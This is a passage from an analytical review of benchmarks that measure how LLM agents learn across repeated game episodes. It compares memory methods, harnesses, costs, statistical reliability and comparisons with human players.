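Li and colleagues also compared five methods of carrying experience from one episode to the next, using Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini. The simplest pastes the raw history into the prompt. In Reflexion, the model writes short lessons after each episode, and in ReasoningBank it turns each success or failure into a few reusable pieces of reasoning. Agent Workflow Memory extracts routines only from successful episodes. EvoTest, which He and colleagues devised, rewrites the player's prompt and a small program that summarises the game state.

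| Method | Kimi K3: gain | Mean | Opus 5: gain | Mean | GPT-5 Mini: gain | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | +17.1 | 50.2 | +21.3 | 53.8 | +9.2 | 22.3 |
| Raw history | +16.9 | 48.0 | +11.4 | 48.2 | +5.9 | 37.3 |
| Reflexion | +14.8 | 40.4 | +11.6 | 48.8 | +3.6 | 34.4 |
| ReasoningBank | +8.3 | 40.1 | +12.3 | 45.3 | −0.4 | 32.5 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | +4.8 | 37.0 | +0.7 | 37.8 | −2.9 | 28.9 |
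| EvoTest | +1.8 | 48.0 | +9.4 | 51.3 | +7.4 | 31.8 |
| No memory | +0.3 | 31.9 | −5.1 | 36.6 | −0.1 | 30.5 |

Li and colleagues argue that raw history can support more learning than summaries, because the agent can return to the original evidence when an early conclusion proves wrong. Their evidence comes mainly from Kimi K3, where raw history beat ReasoningBank and EvoTest by more than chance would likely produce, but its lead over Reflexion was well within the margin of error. With Opus 5, ReasoningBank and Reflexion gained slightly more than raw history, but the differences are too small to rank the three.

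Agent Workflow Memory did little better than no memory, whichever backbone the agent used. It has nothing to store until the agent succeeds, which may never happen in these games. In Poisoner, Opus 5 had the same average, gain and slope with this method as with no memory.

With Kimi K3, EvoTest has as high a mean as raw history, but a gain of only 1.8. In some games, the agent started well, which left little room for a gain. In Lost and Found, where the player has to return property to its owners, it averaged 86.7 and never scored much higher, so it must have scored at least 80 in its first episode. Without memory, Kimi K3 averaged 52.5 in the same game. Experience can't have helped in a first episode, so the early advantage came from luck or from the way EvoTest sets up the player.

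GPT-5 Mini shows the opposite pattern. It gained the most in OpenCode, the harness in which it played worst. Its mean there was 22.3, compared with 30.5 in the simpler harness with no memory. The learning score alone would therefore be a poor basis for choosing a harness for GPT-5 Mini.

### EvoTest and the text adventures

EvoTest had done better on the benchmark for which He and colleagues designed it in 2025. There, an agent repeatedly plays one of six Jericho text adventures, including *Detective*, *Library* and *Zork1*, with at most 110 commands per episode. Between episodes, EvoTest generates several new configurations, each of which combines a prompt, a memory, settings such as the randomness of the player's replies, and rules for consulting the memory. It then chooses between these and the previous configuration by calculating

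$$\hat\mu(\chi) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{1+n(\chi)}}$$

for each configuration $\chi$ and taking the highest result. Here $\hat\mu(\chi)$ is the average score so far with that configuration, $n(\chi)$ is the number of times the player has used it, $N$ is the number of episodes completed, and $\beta$ sets how much the method favours untested options. After four episodes, the second term is 1.18β for an unused configuration and 0.83β for one used once. The previous configuration always stays in the pool, so the player can return to it if a new one does badly.

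He et al. found that EvoTest scored 38 per cent higher than the best method that revises only the prompt, and 57 per cent higher than a method that retrains the model during play. It was also the only method to win any game, completing *Detective* and *Library*.

Its weaker showing in Learn2Play Bench is unlikely to reflect bias, since two of the researchers behind that benchmark, Yibo Li and Bryan Hooi, also worked on EvoTest. The choice of measure explains part of the difference. He and colleagues compare methods by

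$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{e=1}^{K} R(e)}{K\,R_{\max}},$$

where $R(e)$ is the score in episode $e$, $K$ the number of episodes and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible score. This is the average score as a share of the maximum, so an agent that scores 60 per cent throughout gets the same result as one that climbs from 40 to 80. On the equivalent measure in Learn2Play Bench, the mean, EvoTest ties for first place among the five memory methods with Kimi K3 and comes first with Opus 5. It falls behind on gain.

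Some of the rest may come from material about Jericho's public games in the backbones' training data. No other method won a game, which suggests that the models couldn't simply reproduce a full solution. But a model might still match a puzzle in the transcript to one in its training data and add incomplete advice from that data to the next prompt, which would count as learning on this benchmark. Newly written games don't offer that help. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by changing the games' names and descriptions while keeping the puzzles the same.

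### When a written rule stops the search

A wrong conclusion in an agent's notes can keep the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. In GemForge, where the best possible score is 791, the player combines raw materials into simple gems and simple gems into more valuable ones. Any pair that is not a recipe turns into worthless slag. In one trial with EvoTest, Opus 5 tried a single fusion of higher gems, jade with opal, and got slag. The prompt recorded this failure correctly at first. By episode 5, the rewritten prompt prohibited all fusions of higher gems, including untried combinations that would have worked.

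The scores in that trial were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. They stopped rising before the general ban appeared in the prompt, so the ban can't have caused the plateau, although it would have made higher scores hard to reach. The other two trials with EvoTest and Opus 5 peaked at almost the same score.

The GemForge results are also evidence against blaming written summaries in general. Opus 5's normalised peak score averaged only 17.4 out of 100 with raw history and 10.7 with EvoTest, and the trials varied widely. Kimi K3 reached a peak of 81.8 with EvoTest and 28.6 with raw history. Opus 5 drew too broad a conclusion in OpenCode too, even though it could consult its earlier play there. After a failed fusion, it wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

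Li and colleagues suggest linking each written rule to the episodes that support it. The note in the EvoTest trial would then have referred to one failed pair, and a later reading might have shown how little evidence supported the ban. They have not tested this remedy.

### Using a rule in a new situation

Li and colleagues reran the ten reshuffled games with one instance repeated for all ten episodes, to measure how much harder it is to learn when the instance changes. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when the instance stayed the same, but by only 2.23 when it changed. Opus 5 improved by 4.10 points per episode with the same instance and 3.51 with changing ones.

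A recorded episode of SynergyCorp, the office game in which stealing a lunch earns promotion, shows how that can happen. Each boss prefers different behaviour, and the objects on a boss's desk indicate what that boss prefers. Three models faced the same bosses with 30 actions each. Opus 5 had learned in earlier episodes what the objects meant, so it usually chose an effective action at once and scored the maximum of 137. Gemini 3.5 Flash spent one action testing each new boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 worked out every boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

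Small differences between the slopes are hard to interpret. Without memory, Opus 5 had a slope of −0.49 on the repeated instances, although there was no learning and no change in difficulty. Chance can therefore move a slope by nearly as much as the 0.59 points that separate Opus 5's two results. The results also depend on the harness. GPT-5.6-SOL's slope was 1.94 points lower on changing instances than on repeated ones in OpenCode, but 0.19 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. The Codex result may not mean that the agent transferred its knowledge any better, because its slope on the repeated instances was only 2.51, against 3.72 in OpenCode. The agent may have mastered those instances early, in which case its scores would have levelled off and lowered the slope.

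An agent can know the rules and still plan poorly. In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms and must avoid hidden taboos, such as placing an actor next to a scholar. Opus 5 stated two of the taboos correctly in one episode but gave each guest the first suitable room, which left no safe room for the last actor. In the next episode, it kept some rooms free for guests who would be hard to place. Its score rose from 100 to 115 out of 200, but the guests had also changed, so the increase isn't clear evidence that the new plan worked better.

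In the logs, the agents that discovered more about a game did not always score higher. Kimi K3 was the only one of the nine OpenCode backbones examined for rule discovery that worked out all three taboos in any trial, yet it averaged 25.0 in this game, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 37.3 with partial knowledge. Kimi K3 may have understood the last taboo too late to use it. In Dungeon, no agent whose logs the researchers examined mapped all twenty rooms, but Opus 5 found the best possible escape route in every trial when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

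*DiG-bench* (2026), another set of games with hidden rules, can separate discovering the rules from planning with them, because in some runs the experimenters gave Gemini agents the true rules. An agent that still plays badly when given the rules has trouble planning, whereas one that improves a lot had trouble discovering them. Learn2Play Bench has no such condition, so its scores combine the two abilities.

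### How much the harness contributes

Changing the harness can matter more than changing the model. In OpenCode, gains ranged from 9.2 to 25.2 points across the eleven backbones. For Opus 5 alone, gains ranged from 0.7 to 27.1 points across harnesses and memory methods, even excluding the control. It did best in Claude Code, where it peaked at 81.8, slightly above Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode.

| Backbone and harness | Peak | Mean | Gain | Slope |
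|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 | +6.59 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 | +3.71 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 | +5.66 |

For both models, the increase in mean score is several times its standard error. The evidence for larger gains is weaker, with increases of 1.7 standard errors for Opus 5 and 2.2 for GPT-5.6-SOL. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to companies training their models in their own harnesses and adapting those harnesses to the models. That is plausible, but Claude Code and Codex might also be better harnesses for any model. Running each model in the other company's harness would help distinguish these explanations.

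These comparisons give every agent the same number of episodes, but some agents use far more computation in each. With Kimi K3, OpenCode called the model about 8 times per episode and cost an estimated $0.31. It could carry out several moves from one reply, including nine in one GemForge trace. The raw-history method made 27 calls and cost $0.59, because each call included the accumulated record. EvoTest read less text than either but cost $0.66, because it generated more than three times as much text as OpenCode, nearly half of it to rewrite its configuration.

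A better result doesn't always cost more. Opus 5 cost about $0.65 per episode in Claude Code and $2.57 in OpenCode, even though Claude Code processed more text. Claude Code probably reused more cached text, which the provider bills at a lower rate. The agent that learns most per episode may therefore not learn most per dollar, and improving the harness can change either ranking with the same backbone.

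### ARC-AGI-3 and two scores on the same day

In ARC-AGI-3, which hides the goal as well as the rules, an agent earns credit for each level it completes. *Schema* explains that if the agent takes more actions than a first-time human player, its credit is divided by the square of the ratio of its actions to the human's. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count more, and the final score is the average over all the games.

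Scores rose quickly after the benchmark's release in March 2026. The best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent at launch, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, which the Foundation uses to compare models from different companies, according to the Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent in a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

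Managing context means deciding which earlier observations and conclusions the model can still read. This matters a great deal in ARC-AGI-3 because one view of the game has 4,096 cells, so a record of a hundred moves has more than 400,000 cell values. If the harness drops an early observation, the model may have to repeat an experiment, and every repeated move lowers its score. The same model can act straight away when the harness keeps a good record of what the agent has found out.

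Given the two results, a single figure for how well GPT-6 Astra learns new games would be misleading. The lower figure includes difficulties that disappeared with a different harness, and the higher one includes help that other companies' models may not have had. A common harness makes comparisons more even, but it can still suit some models better than others. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent probably owes much to better models, while the further rise to 99.9 per cent must come from the harness or from luck. An older model might not have gained as much from the same harness features, since a weak model may draw few conclusions worth keeping.

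Li and colleagues also object that success in these games depends partly on how well a model interprets images. A model that misreads the grid may fail even though it could have learned the rules from a written description.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports later results on the 25 public games with a custom harness called SARBLOH. In one run, the agent completed 143 of 183 levels and scored 59.4 per cent. In another, with a briefing and a map switched on, it scored 63.5 per cent. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7, because the Foundation's official scores come from games that it withholds. The 4.1-point difference between the two runs is weak evidence that the briefing and map helped, since each set-up had only one full run.

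On the levels it completed in the first run, SARBLOH typically used 23 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. Once it understood a level, it often wrote a Python search program to find a complete route and then carried out the moves together. Some of its efficiency therefore came from planning after it had learned the rules, and counting actions can't separate this from faster learning.

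## Practice followed by a stricter test

An agent scored on the same game it practises can raise its score simply by repeating moves that worked before. EvoTest (He et al.) makes this easy. When the player returns to a situation where a move once raised the score, the harness can add that move to the prompt as a hint. In a text adventure that always starts from the same state, the player can collect the same points again by following a record of those moves. The record is useful in that game, but it would help little if the rooms were rearranged.

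Li and colleagues make stored moves less useful by reshuffling half of their games between episodes. But each episode is still both practice and test, so an agent that tries something risky can lower its score. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) give further reasons not to rely on a single curve, which can hide that an update fits only the most recent tasks, raises costs or makes the agent worse at what it could do before.

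### Lenient practice and a strict test

*S³Gym*, dated September 2026, uses separate episodes for practice and testing. The agent gets 30 practice episodes, with a three-episode test before the first and after every third. The rules are lenient during practice and stricter during tests. The tests also use different random seeds from practice, and the agent keeps no record of the tests.

| Game | Practice | Test |
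|---|---|---|
| "Chess" (predicting where pieces move) | 12 pieces | 22 pieces |
| Minesweeper | Two extra lives | The first mine ends the game |
| Nullify | Puzzles built in 3–7 steps | Puzzles built in 5–10 steps |
| Plants-vs-Zombies | 3 × 7 battlefield | 5 × 6 battlefield |
| Snake | Collisions have no effect | A collision ends the game |
| Tetris | 10 × 10 board | 8 × 8 board |
| Trust Evolution | Mostly easier opponents | All opponents equally likely |

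Lenient rules in practice let an agent survive its mistakes and see more of the game. The agent can also learn bad habits, because the game continues when its snake hits a wall. The learning score compares each test with the first test, so the stricter rules lower the score only if what the agent learned in practice doesn't carry over to the tests.

The harness also withholds the true rewards during practice. The agent must write down the reward it expects with each move, and the harness records this estimate instead of the true reward. In some games the agent can work out the true reward anyway. It can see completed rows disappear in Tetris, and the game history in Trust Evolution includes the payoffs.

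### Raw history against summaries

Seven models from OpenAI and Google, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, played every game under two conditions. In one, the model had the raw history of earlier practice. In the other, it had a list of tips that it wrote from that history before each episode.

Both conditions have a limit of 100,000 tokens, and *S³Gym* cuts "the tail" of the earlier episodes when they no longer fit. If "the tail" means the end of the record, the agent loses its newest practice and cannot learn from later episodes. Thirty episodes of 64 moves would leave about 52 tokens per move, fewer than many of the boards need. Some curves may therefore have flattened because the agent stopped receiving new experience.

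GPT-5.5's results on the chess task show how much the choice of memory can matter. Switching from raw history to summaries raised its positive area (the area above its starting score) from 0.47 to 16.8 and its average test score from 0.017 to 0.533. Both runs must have started close to zero, so the comparison is fair. Raw history can contain the necessary information, since Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.547 with it.

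In Plants-vs-Zombies, GPT-5.5's area fell from 548 with raw history to 33 with summaries, but the two runs don't appear to have started at the same level. With raw history, no checkpoint exceeded 48. A curve that starts at $y_0$ and needs the first three practice episodes to reach that maximum has an area of at most

$$28.5\,(48-y_0),$$

so an area of 548 requires a start of about 29 or less. With summaries, the checkpoints averaged 33.5, and an area of only 33 requires a start of at least about 32.

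The agent has no experience before its first practice episode, so the two starts should differ only by luck. With three test episodes, luck could easily produce this difference, but so could missing data. *S³Gym* excludes checkpoints spoiled by technical failures. GPT-5.5's two averages in this game, 44.033 and 33.500, can't come from 33 whole-number scores (three at each of eleven checkpoints), although all the other models' averages can. Both fit 30 scores, which would mean ten checkpoints. If the missing checkpoint in the summary run was the first, the baseline came from a test taken after practice. A third possibility is that the harness prompted the model for tips before there was any history, in which case the model would have written them from the rules alone.

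With a common start, the gap between the areas would shrink from about 515 to about 360. Raw history still looks much better for GPT-5.5 in this game, judging by the averages of 44.0 and 33.5.

The starting score matters more for Gemini 3.5 Flash in chess, where the area dropped from 12.3 with raw history to zero with summaries. An area of zero means that no later test beat the first, so with summaries the model must have started at its maximum of 0.524. With raw history it started at 0.31 or below. If it had started at 0.524 with raw history too, most of the 12.3 would have disappeared. Its average test score was still much higher with raw history (0.547) than with summaries (0.208).

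### Which games suit a summary

To compare the conditions across models, *S³Gym* divides each positive area by the starting score. On this measure, summaries did better on average in Nullify, Tetris and Trust Evolution, and raw history did better in Minesweeper, Plants-vs-Zombies and Snake. *S³Gym* suggests this is because a short rule, such as keeping the Tetris surface flat, can capture what matters in the first three games, while the others depend on the exact position of each mine, zombie or obstacle.

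The pattern depends on the measure, though this explanation for it sounds reasonable. The next table shows how many models did better with each kind of memory, first by the relative area and then by the plain average of the test scores.

| Game | Relative area: summaries / raw history / tied | Average score: summaries / raw history / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3 / 3 / 1 | 3 / 3 / 1 |
| Minesweeper | 3 / 4 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 0 |
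| Nullify | 4 / 2 / 1 | 4 / 2 / 1 |
| Plants-vs-Zombies | 3 / 4 / 0 | 3 / 4 / 0 |
| Snake | 3 / 4 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 0 |
| Tetris | 5 / 1 / 1 | 4 / 2 / 1 |
| Trust Evolution | 4 / 3 / 0 | 3 / 4 / 0 |
| All games | 25 / 21 / 3 | 27 / 19 / 3 |

Agents scored higher on average with summaries than with raw history in Minesweeper and Snake, where summaries were expected to lose too much detail, and lower in Trust Evolution, where summaries were expected to help. Many of the individual wins were also tiny. For example, GPT-4.1 ate 18 apples in 33 games of Snake with summaries and 17 with raw history.

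Dividing by the starting score exaggerates small changes when that score is near zero. In Trust Evolution, GPT-5.5's relative area was 66.9 higher with summaries. This is more than the total difference for all seven models, so the other six must have done slightly worse with summaries on average. Yet GPT-5.5's average score rose only from 7.8 to 8.7.

The summaries don't settle the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models that succeeded at Minesweeper, wrote that it should open up the areas around zeros, flag mines that could be deduced from the numbers, and uncover only safe cells. GPT-4.1, one of the models that failed at the same game, wrote that it should start in the corners, open up the zeros, flag only mines it was sure of, and stop when no safe move remained. These instructions are nearly the same, and any guide to Minesweeper contains them. The difference in results must come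 from how well each model could follow the advice, or from luck.

Two of the eight published examples also conflict with the main results. In Snake, GPT-4o's summaries reportedly lowered its relative area by 22, but its area with raw history was already zero. For GPT-5.5 in Plants-vs-Zombies, the reported difference is −2.56, but its two areas and starting scores imply a difference of −18 or lower.

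GPT-5.5 may have learned a bad lesson from lenient practice in Trust Evolution, a ten-round game in which the agent and its opponent each choose whether to cooperate or cheat in every round. The agent gets 2 points if both cooperate, 3 if it cheats and the opponent cooperates, −1 if it cooperates and the opponent cheats, and 0 if both cheat. GPT-5.5 concluded in its summary that it should always cheat when the payoffs consistently favoured cheating. Always cheating earns 30 points against an opponent that never retaliates. It earns only 3 against one that cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 20. Most practice opponents were easy, so the rule probably looked better during practice than it was in the test.

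### What three test episodes can support

In a game that an agent either wins or loses, three wins out of three are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 29 to 100 per cent. Even a change from no wins in the first test to three in the last isn't significant at the 5 per cent level. If chance alone decided which three of the six games the agent won, all three wins would fall in the same test one time in ten.

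*S³Gym* also reports the score at the best checkpoint. This score is biased upwards because it is the highest of several, and if the agent's skill never changes, the bias is about 0.9 standard deviations of a single game's score. The average over all the tests is more trustworthy because it uses 33 games. It can show that a model plays better with one memory than with the other, but a learning score also requires a starting level, which comes from only three games.

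More test games would not remove all the luck, because the study's 98 runs include only one for each combination of model, game and condition, and a lucky or unlucky early practice game can shape everything the agent writes afterwards. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, measured how much results varied between runs on web-browsing tasks with GPT-5-mini, running every experiment three times. Adding a memory increased the variation in 17 of 24 cases. On 180 tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and by 7.8 with the ReasoningBank memory. Even with three runs, ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 points over the whole benchmark of 812 tasks was not statistically significant. A single run with three games per test can therefore support only claims about very large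 changes.

A bigger practice set and a second set of hidden tests would help. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs for 16 control tasks, such as driving a car or making a two-legged robot walk. Each agent had 128 practice episodes per task and chose when to use them. The server then tested the versions on 16 hidden cases, picked the best one and scored it on 32 other hidden cases. The second set matters because the version that does best on the first may have been lucky. GPT-5.5's walking program peaked at 271 during the run, but the selected version scored 249 on the final cases.

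The practice record also shows that GPT-5.5 was not misled by one good result in the driving task. Removing a small steering correction helped in one practice case but lowered scores more widely, so the agent put the correction back. If it had been tested only on that one case, it would have had no reason to do so.

GPT-5.5 had the best overall rank, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Wang and colleagues rank the final programs without accounting for how good a program each agent could write before it received feedback. Some of GPT-5.5's lead may therefore come from programming skill it had from the start. Each result also comes from a single run, and GPT-5.5 worked in Codex while the other three worked in Claude Code.

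### Learning stored in the weights

In a separate experiment, *S³Gym* trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on its own practice games. The experimenters kept moves the model had rated highly and removed or corrected those it had rated poorly. They updated the model 19 times and tested each version without any history or notes, so any improvement had to come from the changed weights.

Trust Evolution gave the best result. The model started at 0, peaked at 30 and scored above its start in 18 of the 19 later tests. But its average after training was only 8.7, and the published area implies a final score of about 3.

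A model that always cheats would be expected to produce those numbers, scoring 30 against an opponent that never retaliates, 3 against one that copies the model's last move, and 0 against another that always cheats. If the test opponents changed between checkpoints, the model may have learned to always cheat in the first update and learned nothing afterwards, with the rest of the curve reflecting which opponents it faced.

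The Plants-vs-Zombies score fell from 23 to 6 with the first update and stayed there. The starting score could have been lucky, but the nineteen identical results that followed suggest that training had locked the model into one poor way of playing. Practicing on a smaller battlefield may have taught the model moves that don't work on the larger one. The model may also have rated bad moves highly, so that they were used as training examples.

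Scores on Minesweeper, Nullify and Tetris stayed at zero throughout. A likely reason, which He and colleagues describe, is that a failed game contains few good moves to imitate. A model that never succeeds therefore can't produce the examples it needs to start succeeding. Snake reached 1 in three tests but dropped back to 0 each time, and chess rose from 0 to 0.067 only in the last test.

Qwen3-8B is much smaller than the seven models in the main comparison, so these results are weak evidence of what training would do for GPT-5.5. They do show how much the effect of a single training method can vary across games.

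### Whether an agent can judge its own play

To check how well agents judged their own moves, *S³Gym* compared 116,117 of the estimates they wrote beside those moves with the true rewards. It counted an estimate as correct if it was right about whether the move had earned any reward. Agreement was 0.50 in chess, 0.67 in Trust Evolution and between 0.82 and 0.88 in the other five games.

The high agreement figures are less impressive than they look because most moves in several of these games earn no reward. In those games, an agent could agree with the environment most of the time by always predicting zero. On 15 per cent of moves in Tetris, models predicted a reward that didn't come, while they missed a real one on only 0.2 per cent. They predicted rewards far too often, but their agreement was still 0.85 because rewards were rare.

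Agents also had to give the estimate with the move, before seeing its result. In Trust Evolution, the agent therefore has to guess what the opponent is about to do. In chess, it has to know whether it has just predicted the pieces correctly, and an agent that knew its answer was wrong would presumably have corrected it. "Self-judging" here is therefore mostly prediction, and an agent might judge a move much better after seeing its result.

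An agent can be good at judging whether a move earned something but bad at judging how much. Plants-vs-Zombies had the highest agreement on whether a move earned something, 0.88, and also by far the largest error in the estimated amount, 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error figure may exaggerate the problem, because the scale runs between the most extreme values in each game and a few wild estimates could stretch it.

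*S³Gym* found no evidence that agents that judge their moves well learn more, though one would expect them to, since they know which moves to repeat. For each period of practice between two tests, it correlated the quality of the agent's judgements with the change in score from the first test to the second. The correlation was −0.010 for agreement and −0.018 for accurate sizes. Over whole runs, agreement had a weak negative correlation with the relative area.

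With roughly 980 practice blocks, the 95 per cent interval around the first correlation extends only about 0.06 either way. But each change in score is the difference between two three-game tests, so it is largely luck, which makes real correlations look weaker. If only a tenth of the variation in those changes reflected learning, a true correlation of up to about 0.17 would still fit the data. A strong link between judging and learning is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

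*S³Gym* infers that an agent must also turn its judgement into a rule it can follow in a new position, since it can know that a move was bad without knowing which move would have been good. A simpler explanation is that the agents ignored their own estimates, because the record also contained the boards before and after each move. Giving some agents the true rewards and others random ones would distinguish the two explanations. If neither group's learning changed, the estimates would have played no part in it.

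### Skills applied to altered games

The tests in *S³Gym* use harder versions of the practice games, but mostly keep their basic mechanics. *OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) also changes how a game works after the agent has learned to play it. The benchmark consists of twelve new games built in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine, and agents play them from images of the screen. A Gemini model shown screenshots recognised none of the games, but could describe how half of them worked. New games therefore reduce the help from training data without removing it, because a model can infer how a familiar kind of game works, such as an obstacle course, from the way it looks.

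For the learning experiment, the model plays five episodes and then studies the recordings. It chooses what to look at, lists the causes of failure and writes a skill prompt of at most 1,200 tokens for the next round. A separate language model rejects prompts that contain a memorised map. The reviewing model also keeps a notebook of facts that the player never sees. If a round scores less than half the best score so far, the harness goes back to the best prompt.

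Lin and colleagues ran ten such rounds with four models on two of the games. In LastStand, the player must stay on a platform whose tiles turn red and then fall away, and the score is the share of the maximum time that the player survives. They tested each model's best prompt on three altered versions and compared the results with play without any prompt.

| Model | Starting score | Gain, original game | Gain, new seed | Gain, groups of tiles fall | Gain, falling tiles follow the player |
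|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.147 | +0.641 | +0.279 | −0.168 | +0.011 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.308 | +0.620 | −0.097 | −0.266 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.416 | +0.540 | +0.292 | +0.422 | +0.012 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.230 | +0.701 | +0.266 | −0.062 | +0.017 |

The gain on the original game is measured in the same round used to pick the best prompt, so it includes some luck. Most of the LastStand gains are too large for luck to explain, but the improvement was not stable. Both Claude models had lost 0.40 or more of their best score by the last round.

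The prompts explain much of what happened when groups of tiles began to fall together. Claude Opus 4.6 had written that the player should stand completely still unless its own tile turned red. That works when single tiles fall, because a neighbouring tile is usually safe, but not when the neighbouring tiles fall too. GPT-5.5 had written that the player should make short moves, stop and look again, and stay near the middle of the largest intact area, which is advice that suits both versions.

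Lin and colleagues present it as a central finding that GPT-5.5 improved least on the original game but transferred best. Its small gain is partly a ceiling effect, because it started highest and also finished highest, at 0.956 out of 1, so it had less room to improve. The results do show that a large gain in practice doesn't guarantee transfer, since Claude Opus 4.7 tripled its score and then did worse on all three altered versions than it had without a prompt. Its loss on the new seed is small enough to be chance if that test also had five episodes.

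In SharedFloor, the second game, two copies of a model share a workshop and have to complete orders together. Every prompt helped a little on every altered version, twelve cases in all. GPT-5.5's gain on the original game was only 0.020, less than the 0.025 that picking the best of ten rounds would produce on average if the prompts did nothing. Its gains on the altered versions, from 0.016 to 0.034, are better evidence that it learned something, because those versions weren't used to choose the prompt. But the altered versions only move the workbenches and items, so advice such as leaving an order to a teammate who is already working on it remains correct. None of them changes a rule in a way that makes the advice wrong, as the falling groups of tiles did in LastStand.

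## Comparisons with human players

A ranking compares agents only with one another, so it can't show whether the top agent has learned most of what can be learned from a few games or hardly any of it. People who play the same game the same number of times provide a reference point. If they gain 50 points and the best agent gains 25, there was more to learn than the agent learned. If nobody improves, the game may be too hard to learn in so few attempts. ARC-AGI-3's human standard can't be used for this comparison because it comes from first-time players.

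### Eight students and Twenty Questions

*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024, on two word games. In Twenty Questions, the player must find one of 157 listed words by asking yes/no questions. In Who Is Undercover, all players but one share a secret word, and everyone gives clues and votes to find the odd one out. The study also included competition mathematics, where experience helped none of the models.

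A model with limited experience plays five games before the test, while one with cumulative experience keeps revising its advice to itself over 50 games. The study lists four forms of experience: the full record of the model's games, with results and reflections; advice the model writes from the rules and its games; advice it writes from the rules alone; and advice written by a person. Only the first two contain the model's own play. In pilot tests, the full record cost more and worked less well than the model's advice, so the main tests left it out.

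| Advice given to the model | Twenty Questions score: GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Undercover wins per 32 games: GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| From the rules alone | 0.220 | 0.137 | 0.203 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| From the rules and five games | 0.256 | 0.281 | 0.275 | 5.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Written by a person | 0.271 | 0.262 | 0.276 | 6 | 11 | 13 |

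Experience-based advice beat no advice in all six comparisons, but the margins were tiny. Twenty Questions is scored with NDCG, a standard ranking measure. A correct guess on question $k$ scores $1/\log_2(1+k)$, which is 0.315 on the eighth question and 0.228 on the twentieth, and a failure scores zero. Claude's gain of 0.017 over 32 games is therefore equivalent to finding about two more words. In Who Is Undercover, the reported improvements of 10 to 25 per cent amount to at most one extra win in 32 games.

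Advice based on the rules alone is a better control, because the model also wrote that text. Experience-based advice beat it by wider margins in Twenty Questions, which suggests that the five games supplied something useful. However, much of that difference arose because the rules-only advice hurt performance. In Undercover, Claude won twice as many games with rules-only advice as with experience-based advice.

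Eight undergraduate and doctoral students then played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions for $10 each. Wang and colleagues compared them with Claude, the best model in the cumulative test, using a running average of the scores $r(i)$:

$$R(t)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} r(i).$$

All eight students finished above Claude, and the steadier ones scored close to a player who halves the list with every question. This is good evidence that they played better but weaker evidence that they learned faster, because a running average also rewards a strong start. The study reports that people improved noticeably after a single game, but part of that improvement may have come from getting to know the 157 words.

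Wang and colleagues conclude that people also improve more steadily than models, but they divided the eight students into two groups by how much their scores varied, so not all of the students were steady. Among the models, Claude did better with experience than without it, mostly in the first five rounds, after which the gap narrowed. GPT-4o slightly outperformed its own baseline after 15 to 20 rounds, and DeepSeek-V3 declined after five. Each curve averages only three runs, and a few lucky early games would produce a narrowing gap like Claude's, because a running average dilutes early luck as more games are added.

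### Better decisions before more wins

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (August 2026) examines the moves players choose. Its 32 participants played 709 games. The analysis covers 12 people in Four in a Row, 11 in Othello on a six-by-six board and 9 in CircleCat, where the player places walls to trap a cat before it reaches the edge. Each person played at least 11 complete games and reported no recent experience with the game.

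Each game has an obvious but short-sighted way to play: extending or blocking the most visible line, flipping the most discs, or placing a wall next to the cat. To measure whether players move beyond this greedy choice, the study scores every legal move with a solver, a search five moves deep, or a formula for how well a wall contains the cat. If $V(s_t,a)$ is the value of move $a$ in position $s_t$, the measure is

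$$\mathrm{GVD}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\left[P_t(a_t)-P_t(g_t)\right],\qquad P_t(a)=\frac{\exp(V(s_t,a)/\tau_s)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(V(s_t,a')/\tau_s)}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the player's move, $g_t$ is the greedy move and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of positions. The function $P_t$ converts the values of the legal moves into shares that add up to 1, and $\tau_s$ controls how strongly the shares favour the best moves. A player who always makes the greedy move scores zero. A second measure, greedy trap avoidance, uses only positions where the greedy move is clearly worse and counts how often the player makes a better one. Any better move counts, so even a random player will avoid some traps.

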